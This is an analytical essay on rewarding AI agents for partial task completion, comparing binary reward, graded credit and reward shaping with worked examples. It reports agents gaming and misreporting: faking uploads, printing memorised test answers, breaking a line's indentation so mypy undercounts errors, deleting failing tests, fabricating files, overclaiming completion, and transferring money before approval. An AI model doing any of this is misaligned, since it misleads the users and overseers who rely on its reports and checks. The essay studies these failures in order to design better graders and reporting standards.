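Gates work badly on requirements that the agent can't meet. If the upload in the export task were mandatory, all four endings would score as they do under the binary reward. Bank-World's tasks avoid this because each has a reference solution that earns full marks. In one task, a refund depends on missing instructions from an account's co-owner, and the agent meets the requirement by asking for them, even if they don't arrive during the run. A designer who foresees an obstacle can often word a requirement this way, to cover only what the agent controls.

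### A bonus for finishing everything

A designer may also want full completion to be worth much more than near-completion. Ma and colleagues do this by adding the two kinds of reward together. With $\Phi_T$ for the share of checks that pass at the end of the rollout, the score is

$$S = R_{\text{binary}} + c\,\Phi_T, \qquad c = 0.5$$

They illustrate it with a phone alarm task. The user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and the Gym and Work alarms switched off, which makes three checks. Rollout A reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. It passes no checks and scores 0. Rollout B moves the wake-up alarm and switches off Gym but misses Work. It passes two of three checks and scores 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.333. Rollout C passes all three checks and scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

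Under a binary reward, A and B would get the same advantage. With the combined score, B's advantage is −0.353 and A's is −0.776, so an update that compares the three rollouts discourages B less than A. A failed rollout cannot outscore a successful one, because a failure scores at most 0.5 and a success always scores 1.5.

Rollout B ends by declaring the task complete, although the Work alarm is still on. The checks inspect only the alarms, so B would also have scored 0.333 if its final message had admitted this. ProCredit assigns finer credit to individual turns, but it would not reward the admission either, because B's last turn changes no alarm and so adds no progress.

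### How graded credit differs from reward shaping

Reward shaping also gives extra rewards for intermediate progress, but its purpose is to help an agent in training learn a task whose real reward comes only at the end. The agent may learn to collect the extra rewards instead. For example, if an export agent earned a bonus each time it converted a file, it could repeatedly convert a file and delete the result until its budget ran out.

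Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer assigns each state of the environment a number, its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each turn. Deleting the file then costs exactly what converting it earned. Using progress as the potential, and with no discounting of later rewards, the payments over a whole rollout form a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate terms cancel:

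$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) = c\,(\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + c\,(\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \dots + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{T-1}) = c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$$

Only the first and last potentials remain in the total. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind doesn't change which policies are best. Ma and colleagues point out that, for tasks that end, the theorem requires the potential to be zero in the final state. The last shaping reward therefore cancels all the credit the agent has received for progress, even if the task is unfinished, and the total is $-c\,\Phi_0$. Every rollout of a task starts from the same state, so this total is the same for all of them and can't affect how they compare.

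ProCredit pays for progress in the same way but leaves out the final repayment. For the alarm task, the difference looks like this:

| Rollout | Final progress | Binary reward | Binary reward plus potential-based shaping | ProCredit's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reads the list only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, misses the Work alarm | 2/3 | 0 | 0.333 − 0.333 = 0 | 0.333 |
| C, does everything | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 1.5 |

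Graded credit therefore deliberately changes the objective. The change is harmless on a task that some policy can complete every time, since Ma and colleagues prove that the policies with the highest expected score are then exactly those that always succeed. The proof doesn't cover tasks that no policy can finish. On the export task, every honest policy gets a binary reward of 0, whether it delivers four parts or none. Potential-based shaping keeps these policies tied, while graded credit favours delivering the four parts.

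The change also matters for tasks that are hard but possible. Suppose an agent can either safely finish four fifths of a task or try a risky approach that completes all of it one time in ten and otherwise produces nothing. A binary reward favors the risky approach, which scores 0.1 on average against 0 for the safe one. Under ProCredit's score, the safe approach gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the risky one 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The two are equal when $c$ is 1/7, so $c$ determines how large a chance of full success the agent should give up for reliable partial work. Most users would probably prefer the safe approach, but a designer who wants agents to persist with hard problems might not.

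### What faking still earns

The four endings of the export task score as follows if the grader accepts a faked upload 30% of the time:

| Ending | Binary reward | Graded credit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest partial delivery | 0 | 0.8 |
| Faked upload | 0.3 on average | 0.86 on average |
| Silent partial delivery | 0 | 0.8 |
| Giving up at once | 0 | 0 |

The fake earns 0.8 for the four real parts and an average of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the upload. Graded credit reduces the gain from faking, which was 0.3, to 0.06 but doesn't remove it. In general the gain is $q\,w$, where $w$ is the weight of the faked requirement, so faking a more important part gains more. If the upload carried 0.6 of the weight, faking it would gain 0.18.

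A completion bonus increases the gain from faking again, because a fake that passes also earns the bonus. Under ProCredit's formula, honest partial delivery of the export task would score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a faked upload would score 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.73 on average. The gain is 0.33 out of a maximum of 1.5, or 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is closer to the binary reward's 0.3 than to the 0.06 of a plain weighted sum. A large bonus meant to encourage full completion is therefore likely to bring back much of the incentive to fake it.

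Even a gain of 0.06 may not stay small in training. Suppose a GRPO group contains one fake that passes, with a score of 1, and seven honest deliveries that score 0.8. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is five times smaller than under a binary reward, so the fake still gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest rollout −0.38, the same as under a binary reward. Some other methods preserve the size of the gap. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts without dividing. It would give the fake +0.2 under graded credit and +1 under a binary reward.

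GRPO gives the honest rollouts higher advantages when the group is more varied. If one rollout passes by faking, five deliver honestly and two give up, the advantages are about +1.02 for the fake, +0.48 for each honest delivery and −1.70 for each rollout that gave up. The fake still gets the largest advantage, but the update now reinforces honest work too.

The table also assumes that a caught fake loses only the credit for the upload, so the agent loses nothing by trying. If a gate set the whole score to zero for a caught fake, faking the upload would score 0.3 on average, compared with 0.8 for honest delivery. Faking would score higher only if the grader missed more than 80% of fakes. The gate would not penalize an honest failure, but the grader would have to distinguish a faked upload from a genuine attempt that failed, which is harder than checking whether the file arrived. Silent partial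 delivery would still score 0.8, because the agent has faked nothing.

### When the parts don't add up

A grader can score each subgoal separately, but the user may not want one without the others. A weighted sum of finished parts can then give credit for work the user doesn't want.

Partial work can be worse than none, but subgoal weights that are never negative can't express this. WebShop rewards the agent only when it buys something, so an agent that buys the hard-soled sneakers scores 0.75 and an agent that buys nothing scores 0. Every WebShop request has at least one matching product, so the agent can always buy a suitable one. In a real shop with no suitable sneakers, a user would probably rather be told so than receive the wrong pair.

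Steps that are each correct can also combine into a wrong result. In one Bank-World task, the agent has to credit a customer for two returned payments after deducting fees. It can credit the net amounts, or credit the full amounts and charge the fees separately. In 27 of 32 attempts, the models credited the net amounts and then charged the fees as well, which left the customer $344.20 short in most of these attempts. A grader that checked each step separately might accept both, since each belongs to a valid solution. Rupawalla instead checks the combined effect on the account, which accepts both valid methods and rejects the mixture. In the formula, the credits and fees form one subgoal with a single check.

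Tasks in which order matters raise a similar problem, because the final state doesn't always show when things happened. In another task, Gemini had approval to transfer $43,650 but found evidence that the right amount was $51,800. It asked for approval of the larger sum, saw that the request was still pending and transferred the money anyway. The manager approved the request about three minutes later. By the end, the larger transfer and its approval were both on record, so a check of the final state alone could have passed. The benchmark also keeps a journal of every action with its time, and the attempt scored zero. ProCredit's checks are unordered, so they would need a similar record of timing before they could score such a task.

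The hardest case is when the finished parts are worthless without the missing one. Suppose the company wants the export only because the partner needs the data tonight, and has no other use for the converted files, tests or documentation. A score of 0.8 then greatly overstates what the agent delivered. The designer can correct this by putting all the weight on the upload or making it mandatory, but either change restores the binary reward and its full incentive to fake success. The only useful thing the agent can still do is promptly report that the upload failed and why, so that somebody can find the credentials tonight, but no weighting of the five requirements rewards that report.

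## What graded credit does to learning, and how it is gamed

Graded credit rewards honest partial work, and it might also make training more efficient, because the model can learn from rollouts that a binary reward lumps together as failures. In a direct test on programming problems, it sped up early training but did not improve the final result.

### Pass-rate reward against binary reward

Li and colleagues, who defined the two rewards for code, trained the same models once with each reward and kept everything else fixed. Several 2025 training recipes, including the one for Xiaomi's MiMo model, had already adopted pass rates because a binary reward gives no signal when every program in a group fails. Those recipes gave little evidence about the effect of the reward alone.

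The training set held 3,521 problems from LeetCode and the benchmark LiveCodeBench, and the test set held 403 newer ones. Each of the 768 updates used 64 problems with 16 programs per problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B reason before they answer, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not. The researchers trained all three models with GRPO and also trained the DeepSeek model with RLOO.

They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes every test. So pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@16 is roughly the share of problems that the model can solve at all in 16 tries. The test results, in percent, were:

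| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass-rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With the DeepSeek model and GRPO, pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but its lead had almost disappeared by the end. On single attempts, the two rewards finished within 0.3 points in three of the four comparisons, and pass-rate reward was 2.2 points behind in the other. On 16 attempts, pass-rate reward was behind in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. The paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so any one of these gaps could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain all four gaps on 16 attempts.

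If two models have equal pass@1 but one has lower pass@16, that one solves fewer problems but solves them more consistently. Pass-rate reward seems to have had this effect, though only slightly.

The researchers also checked whether the two rewards led the DeepSeek model to solve different problems. The two GRPO runs agreed on 97% of the training problems, with both solving 2,650 and both failing 774. The binary run alone solved another 52, and the pass-rate run alone solved another 45. If graded credit helped the model solve problems that were too hard for a binary reward, the pass-rate run should have solved many more than 45 problems that the binary run failed.

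The early lead was weaker under RLOO, probably because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group and RLOO does not. GRPO therefore learns much faster from partial successes when full ones are rare, whether or not they are worth learning from.

Li and colleagues tried two modified rewards with the DeepSeek model and GRPO. The first gave harder tests more weight, imitating MiMo's scheme. They had three models of different strength attempt each problem and labelled the tests passed least often as hard. This reward reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, no better than the plain pass-rate reward. The second used pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as binary reward throughout. A better version of either may exist, because Xiaomi has not published all the details of MiMo's weighting and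 the researchers did not tune the training settings for each reward.

### Why partly correct programs mislead the update

Many programs passed some of a problem's tests but not all of them, so pass rates were not close to binary. Among groups whose programs did not all score the same, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups scored between 0 and 1. Since there were plenty of score differences for the update to use, Li and colleagues looked at the direction in which it moved the model.

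They took an early checkpoint from the pass-rate run and selected problems on which none of the 16 programs passed every test. For 392 of these, the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 could supply a reference program that did. The researchers then made one small update from the 16 failed programs, weighted by their normal GRPO advantages, and measured how much more probable the reference program became:

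$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_{\text{full}}$ is the reference program, and $\pi_{\theta}$ and $\pi_{\theta'}$ are the model before and after the update. A positive $\Delta$ means that the update moved the model towards a correct solution. For the groups of failed programs, $\Delta$ was close to zero with pass-rate reward and exactly zero with binary reward, which gives all 16 programs the same score. Under either reward, $\Delta$ became noticeably more positive when the researchers added a rewritten copy of the reference program, with a reward of 1, to the group. So in the groups where only pass-rate reward gives the model anything to learn from, it taught the model almost nothing about solving the problem.

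The researchers next updated on one failed program at a time, for 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some updates made the reference more probable and others made it less probable, so their effects largely cancelled.

For example, one problem asks for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells of an input grid, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the cells into a single very large integer and divided it by each cell. It passed 84% of the tests and timed out on the rest. Another program was closer to the reference solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Pass-rate reward reinforced the first program and discouraged the second, even though the second needed only a small fix and the first needed a different method to pass every test.

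To find out how common such cases are, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the reference. It sorted them into near misses, which a small fix could repair, and dead ends, which used a different core algorithm, were too slow, or relied on a rule of thumb that happened to suit the tests. The group contained both in 318 of the 392 problems. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best-scoring dead end passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss. In 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), at least one dead end had a positive advantage while at least one near miss had a negative one.

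Repeating the sorting with differently worded prompts and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge changed the 36.5% figure little, with results from 28.8% to 37.4%. The 57.4% figure was less stable, and fell to between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4. Dead ends do sometimes outscore near misses, but how often depends a good deal on the judge that labels them. In about two thirds of problems, the best dead end does not outscore the best near miss, so the pass rate does contain some information about how close a program is to being correct.

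One result does not fit this explanation well. The probe used an early checkpoint, from the period when pass-rate reward does best, but detected almost no progress in the groups where that reward should help most. The early lead may have come from other groups, or the probe may have missed some progress because it tracks a single reference program and most problems have many correct solutions.

### Printed answers and cheap points

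The dead ends in that study were mostly honest attempts that happened to score well. A model can also learn to collect partial credit without attempting the problem.

In *DeepCoder*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained an open 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems with a strictly binary reward. They decided against a reward of $K/N$ for passing $K$ of $N$ tests because the model might learn to print the answers to public tests, or settle for passing simple edge cases. Suppose a problem has 15 tests and its description shows two of them with their answers. A program that recognises those two inputs and prints the matching answers scores 2/15, or about 0.13, by pass rate, and 0 under a binary reward. If the other 15 programs in its group pass nothing, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87 under the pass-rate reward, the same as if it had solved the problem.

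Luo and colleagues found that problems with few tests encouraged the model to recognise common test cases and print memorised answers, and they dropped every problem with fewer than five tests. A binary reward still allows this if the model has memorised every answer, but a pass-rate reward ($K/N$) gives credit for even one. The paper doesn't report a training run with $K/N$ reward, so this added risk is a reason for caution and not a measured effect.

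A program can pass some tests without memorizing their answers. If a problem asks whether a schedule is possible, and the answer to 12 of its 20 tests is "no", a one-line program that always prints "no" scores 0.6. A sound algorithm with a small mistake that makes it fail ten of the tests scores 0.5.

Agents can farm easy subgoals in the same way. In the export task, the documentation and the data conversion each carry 0.2 of the weight, although the conversion is much more work. If the grader only checks that a documentation file exists, a file with one heading earns the full 0.2. If the grader only checks that the agent's own tests pass, the agent can write tests that check nothing. Giving harder requirements more weight reduces the reward for this but requires a good measure of difficulty, and Li and colleagues' reweighted reward did no better than the plain one.

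Credit for intermediate stages can pay even more for even less. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, designed a reward for programs that read an input and print an answer. They had noticed that about a quarter of failures printed nothing at all, often because the program computed a value and never displayed it. A binary reward scores such a near miss the same as a syntax error, so they credited each stage on the way to a working program. The total reward is 0.6 times this functional score plus 0.4 times a security score, which is 1 when a scanner finds nothing suspicious:

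| What the program does | Functional score | Total reward if the scanner finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 0 | 0.40 |
| Parses but crashes | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Runs and prints nothing | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Prints anything, passes no test | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Passes half the tests | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Passes all the tests | 1 | 1 |

A program that only prints "hello" gets 0.76, and solving the whole problem adds only 0.24. Sijwali and Saha trained with PPO, which makes a rollout more probable when it earns more than a separate model predicted. While most of the programs a model writes crash or print nothing, printing "hello" earns more than predicted, so PPO makes it more probable.

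Their pilot tested each model on 20 prompts, too few to show whether this happened. The best trained version produced valid Python for 60% of them, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning, and its program passed at least one test for one prompt. Two other trained versions did worse than the starting model, with 15% and 25% valid. The paper acknowledges that it had no run with a binary reward for comparison. It also reports mean total rewards of 0.40 and 0.41, which are below the minimum of 0.45 that the staged formula would give if 45% to 60% of programs parsed. We therefore can't use these averages to tell how many programs stopped at the printing stage.

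### A score of 0.996 for code that doesn't parse

Graded scores can also be wrong because the grader miscounts. In the type-error experiment, one run with proportional grading scored 0.996. The agent had rewritten three files of the package and tried to commit, but the hook blocked the commit because line 71 of one file was wrongly indented, which is a syntax error. The final check found one error left out of 258, so the score was 257/258.

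That count depends on how the type checker handles a syntax error. According to mypy's documentation page *Error codes enabled by default*, most syntax errors are "blocking errors", which a programmer cannot silence with a comment. In an older copy of the mypy source code, the checker stops the analysis after the file that contains a blocking error. The one error left was therefore probably the syntax error itself, and mypy had probably stopped before it could count the remaining type errors. The agent's final message supports this, since it mentioned type errors still left throughout the codebase. The score doesn't show how many there were, and Python can't run a file that has a syntax error.

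An agent could exploit this deliberately. If the grader counts the errors that mypy prints, an agent that repairs nothing and breaks the indentation of one line would probably also score 0.996. An agent could also add comments that tell mypy to ignore each faulty line, and earn 1/258 per comment. A designer can close the first loophole by treating a blocking error as a failed measurement, or by requiring the package to parse and run before any fixed errors count. To close the second, the grader has to check for new comments of this kind.

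### Settling

Settling means stopping after earning credit for the easy parts of a task, even though the agent could still achieve the rest. It involves no deception, and graded credit can make it the best policy.

Suppose the finished parts of a task have earned credit $b$, and one requirement with weight $w$ remains. Another attempt at it succeeds with probability $p$, and with probability $r$ it breaks the finished work and loses $b$. Trying again raises the expected score only if

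$$p\,w > r\,b$$

In the version of the export task where the upload is hard but possible, $p = 0.1$, $w = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$. The left side of the condition is 0.02, so an agent that breaks its finished work more than one time in 40 scores higher by stopping. Under a binary reward, the agent has no partial credit to lose and should always try again. The condition gets harder to satisfy as the agent finishes more, because $b$ grows while $w$ stays the same. If the designer also penalizes time or token use, stopping becomes even more attractive.

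A bonus for finishing everything counteracts this. Under ProCredit's formula, the upload would raise the score from 0.4 to 1.5, so trying again would be worthwhile unless attempts broke the finished work more than about one time in four. But the bonus also raises the gain from faking the upload.

There is little direct evidence of settling. The run that scored 0.996 looks like an example, since the agent stopped after 43 of its 100 steps, acknowledged that type errors remained, and said that the essential requirements were met. But it was a single run from an experiment that involved no training. The lower pass@16 in the study of pass rates could mean that the model settles for partial solutions to hard problems, but the conflicting updates would explain it equally well. A trainer could measure settling more directly by counting the rollouts that end with budget left and a feasible requirement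 untried.

A grader that checks only whether the file arrived gives the same score to an agent that rightly stops because the upload is impossible and to one that gives up too early.

### Training on one score and reporting another

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using graded scores only for measurement. The VH-GPO study (Li and colleagues, a different team) did this with WebShop, where only a perfect purchase earned the task reward in training.

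Unlike a success rate, the graded score shows how bad the failures are. After training with ordinary GRPO, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion both satisfied the request in 71.6% of episodes, but their average graded scores were 86.0 and 83.4 out of 100. These figures imply that the smaller model's unsuccessful episodes averaged about 51 and the larger model's about 41. The difference is within the variation between runs, but a developer would want to know about a gap like this before deploying either model. Training put no pressure on the models to exploit the score because it was never used as a reward.

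With a binary reward, many groups of attempts fail completely and give no training signal. VH-GPO lets a second, frozen model take over from a point the failing agent reached. If the second model finishes the task, and the first can also finish from partway along the second model's path, training uses the result. On WebShop, the success rate rose from 71.6% to 77.3% for the smaller model and from 71.6% to 79.7% for the larger. Graded credit is therefore not the only remedy for a lack of signal, provided that some model can finish the task.

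### Solvable problems and partly achievable tasks

Together these results make a reasonable case against graded credit. It brought no lasting gain in the best comparison available, it rewards some behaviour that doesn't lead to a solution, and agents can earn it with very little work. But the comparison measured full solutions to solvable problems. Luo and colleagues also removed every problem whose official solution failed a test, which is roughly how one would remove impossible tasks from a training set.

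Without credentials, the export task has no full solution, so Pass@k would be zero for every honest agent and there would be no correct reference program to measure progress against. Under a binary reward, only fakes that the environment accepts would produce an update. VH-GPO's rescue would not help, because the second model could not finish the upload honestly either, and if it faked one that the environment accepted, training would teach the first model to do the same. Despite its faults, graded credit can still distinguish an agent that delivers four parts from one that delivers none. The study of pass rates did not test this, and it lists agents that do software development among its limits.

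Its explanation also depends on what the checks measure. The tests for a programming problem all check one property, whether the program is correct, and a program that passes 84% of them is not 84% of a solution. The export task's requirements are mostly separate products. The company can use the converted data and its documentation even if the upload never happens, so a score of 0.8 reflects something it receives. If the parts are useless without each other, the export task is much more like a programming problem, and the case against graded credit applies in full.

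This suggests using both rewards at different levels. The grader can score each requirement all-or-nothing, so the conversion earns its 0.2 only if all its tests pass, and then add up the scores. An agent then gains nothing by passing only the easy half of the conversion tests, but it still earns credit for the conversion when the upload is impossible. None of these studies trained an agent this way. The method would not stop an agent from settling for partial credit, and a faked requirement would still earn credit if the grader accepted it.

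Graded credit also seems to reduce performance on solvable tasks only modestly. In the four comparisons, it lowered scores by at most 2.2 points with a single attempt and about 2 points with 16 attempts. If a good share of a developer's training tasks contain something impossible, and the developer can't tell in advance which ones, graded credit is probably worth that loss.

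## What an explicit report of unmet requirements must say

Graded credit gives partial delivery of the export task 0.8 whether or not the agent reports what is missing. To reward an agent for reporting it, a grader needs a definition of an explicit report that is strict enough to exclude "some items may need follow-up".

Existing guidance is short. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a rule from Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should behave, which says that if Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or "make any ways in which it is failing to do so clear". Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* what specific information an agent owes the user about how a task went, and call the question under-researched.

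### The parts of an adequate report

An unmet-requirement report is the part of an agent's final message that names each requirement it did not meet and says why. For each of these requirements, the agent should give:

- the requirement itself, in the terms of the instruction
- its status, which is one of: not tried, tried and failed, done but unverified, impossible
- the obstacle
- evidence that the user can check, such as an error message or a line in a log
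- what the agent delivered in its place, if anything
- what the user has to do next

The user's next step depends on the requirement's status. If the agent never tried the upload, the user can tell it to try. If it tried and failed, someone has to diagnose the error. If the upload ran but nobody confirmed that the files arrived, someone has to ask the partner. If the upload is impossible without a password, the user has to find one or drop the requirement. An unverified requirement may turn out to be met, but the user can't rely on it yet, so it belongs in the report.

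Asking for a status may be enough to make a model more honest. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as an account balance with a tool that never returned anything usable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either stated a value it didn't have or declined with a false reason. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt requiring the model to write whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before it answered, the rate fell to 0.87%. Telling the model more firmly to rely on the tool's output helped little. They conclude that the model had lacked a named state of failure to report. The test involved one question and one tool at a time, so the effect could easily be smaller at the end of a task that took hours.

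Evidence needs the most care, because a real result may come from testing something other than what the report claims. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version, which was still running. The paper recommends that an agent state which version its claim is about, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified. In another case, a plugin started successfully in a test with a simulated client, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung. The paper's corrected report keeps the test result and adds that startup in the real program still needs to be checked.

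### A good and a bad report on the export task

A good final message for the export task might read:

> I read and converted the data, wrote the tests and documented the tool. I could not upload the result, so the partner does not have the files yet. I tried to connect twice, and the server rejected both attempts because they had no password (upload.log, lines 12 and 31). I searched the settings file and the project folder and found no credentials. The upload is impossible until someone supplies them. The converted files are in the folder "outgoing". I also wrote a script, send.sh, that should upload them, but I have not tested it against the real server. The remaining steps are to get a login from the partner, add it to the settings file, run the script and check that the files arrived.

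The first paragraph names the missing requirement and its consequence. The second gives the obstacle, the evidence and the status, and the third describes the substitute and the remaining steps. The agent separately marks the script as done but unverified. If the missing password had blocked several requirements, the agent could have reported them together.

A bad message might read:

> The export tool is ready! I read and converted all the data, wrote a full set of passing tests, documented the tool and implemented the upload to the partner's server. You may want to review the configuration before using it in production.

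If the agent wrote the same script, it could defend almost every clause of this message, since "implemented the upload" is true of the code. But the user asked for the files to be on the partner's server, and can't tell from the message that they aren't there.

Smyth and colleagues quote a real message of this kind. An agent reviewing a payments service wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of the modules, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents.

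They also quote a much better report. Claude Opus 5, asked to vet 240 mathematical proofs, wrote that it had read 74 line by line, broke that number down by folder, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder the main gap in its account. The transcript confirmed this. The message includes the requirement, the status and checkable evidence, as defined above, but the quoted passage includes no reason why the proofs went unread. All 240 would have fitted in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so there was no obvious obstacle to reading them all.

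### Messages that resemble a report

Agents write several kinds of message that acknowledge a problem, or seem to, without giving the user this information:

| Message | Example from the export task | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm not able to send data to outside servers." | The obstacle is false, and the agent may have left the other four parts undone |
| Apology | "Sorry, I couldn't finish everything you asked for." | The user can't tell what is missing |
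| Blanket disclaimer | "Please check everything before relying on it." | It applies equally to finished and unfinished work |
| Omission | A list of the four finished parts | The user has to notice that the fifth is absent |
| Overclaim | "All five parts are complete." | It is false |

A refusal is accurate if the agent's record supports the reason it gives. Sethi and colleagues use the term "unfaithful refusal" when, for example, an agent says it can't access account balances, but it has a tool for looking them up that has just returned a garbled number. They count this as dishonest, as they do inventing a balance, because it gives the user a false reason for the missing value.

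*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, August 2026), from the AI research organisation Transluce, used a judge model to look for overselling in real coding sessions. Some sessions came from Transluce's own staff and the rest from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. An agent oversells when its messages would leave a reasonable user believing the work is more complete, or better checked, than the transcript supports. The judge was told to accept a hedge only if it names the specific gap. Inviting the user to get in touch about any issues doesn't disclose that the agent never ran certain tests, and admitting one gap doesn't disclose another.

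### Hard cases

Suppose the export agent writes an upload function that returns an invented confirmation number, puts the comment "placeholder, no credentials" beside it in the code, and lists the upload as implemented. Guo and colleagues would not count this as fabrication, because they score an agent that fabricates a file as honest if either the file or the final message contains any hint that the content is synthetic. When GPT-5 had no tool for downloading a requested file, it frequently wrote the file itself but consistently labelled the content as synthetic, so its fabrication rate was only 5%. In the same tasks, it left the failed download unreported 72.5% of the time.

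A code comment helps a programmer who later opens the file, but a user who reads only the final message won't see it. A message that doesn't mention the placeholder is inadequate, and one that presents the upload as working is an overclaim. The placeholder would be acceptable if the agent described it in the message as a stand-in for the real upload.

Weakened tests are harder to judge, because the agent can truthfully say that all tests pass. In a session that Zhang describes, an agent converting a set of integration tests failed to convert one and deleted it. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, but its summary marked the conversion as finished. In an adequate report, the agent would name the deleted test and say that it had tried and failed to convert that test. Transluce distinguishes repairing a test from weakening it by asking whether the test can still catch the errors it used to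 catch. For example, adding a missing required field to a test's sample data is a repair, while deleting the assertion that failed weakens the test.

Disclosing a weakened test makes the agent's message honest, but the agent still needs permission to weaken the test. Transluce's judge counts a weakened check as evasion of oversight even if the agent discloses it, unless the user authorised it. It found some evasion of oversight, including skipped reviews and disabled checks, in 14.7% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions.

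An agent can also change what a requirement means without saying so. One agent in SWE-chat reported building a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but it had built a "Load more" button. The export agent could do the same by treating "upload the result" as "prepare the result for upload" and then reporting success. The report therefore has to state the requirement in the instruction's own terms. If the instruction is ambiguous, the agent has to choose a reading, and it can do so honestly by stating which one it chose. But if it switches to an easier reading after failing to meet the intended one, the original requirement is still unmet.

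Another difficult case is a gap that the agent mentions only late in a long message. Transluce's judge accepts a gap that the agent flags anywhere in the same message, even briefly. Smyth and colleagues also accept a disclosure in the saved report that accompanies the message. In one run they count as an admission, an agent reviewing about 100 configuration files described a "full read" of most groups of files and a "targeted sweep" of the others. All 15 files it never opened were in the groups it had swept, so the description was accurate, but a hurried reader could take it for a complete review.

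An agent that mentions an unmet requirement only late in its message hasn't lied, so it makes sense to accept the message when measuring honesty, but an adequate report should mention the gap early. If the first line is "the export tool is complete" and the missing upload comes up much later, many users will act on the first line. A reasonable standard is that someone who reads only the first paragraph should know that something is missing, even if the details come later.

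Finally, an agent may declare a requirement impossible without trying it. Suppose the export agent never looks for a password and writes that the upload is impossible for lack of credentials. This happens to be true in the standard version of the task, but the agent didn't know that, and it would be false if the password were in the settings file. The correct status is "not tried". Transluce similarly saw that agents that skipped failing tests often said the failures came from unrelated files or predated their changes, but rarely checked. If an agent has a good reason not to try, for instance because a failed login could lock the partner's account, it can report "not tried" and give that reason.

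### How agents report blocked tasks

Existing measurements mostly ask a simpler question, which is whether the agent discloses the gap at all. Guo and colleagues tested this on blocked tasks. They ran 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 tasks in which a tool was broken or missing or a file was not what the user thought. A judge model then compared each final response with what it knew about the obstacle. The averages were:

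| Obstacle | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading a file were disabled | Did not report the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacked the information needed | Did not report this | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was not | Answered from the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% |
| No tool for downloading a file | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% |
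| | Fabricated the file | 22.3% |
| The file to download did not exist | Did not report this | 60.7% |
| | Fabricated the file | 45.0% |

Like the export task, the download tasks combine a blocked step with a second task. When the researchers removed the second task for three of the most deceptive models, the share of runs that left the download failure unreported fell from 90% to 70% for one and from 90% to 76% for another, but barely changed for the third. The agent may overlook a failure more easily when it has something else to report.

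Many of the file-reading tasks also required an answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list. Removing that requirement reduced unreported failures from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5% for the same three models. A fixed format can leave the agent nowhere to put a report, so a developer who wants honest reports should include a field for them. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but they still concealed the problem in 25% to 50% of runs.

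Their definition of deception is useful for partly achievable tasks, with one change. Let $\Phi$ be 1 if a task looks successful and 0 if it doesn't. The agent deceives the user when the final response $R_f$ makes the task with goal $g$ look successful but the full record $\tau$ does not:

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

Under this definition, an agent that finishes four of five parts and says nothing about the fifth is hard to classify, because $\Phi$ applies to the task as a whole. Applying the test to each requirement separately solves this and would also reveal the opposite error, reporting finished work as undone.

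### How agents report ordinary work

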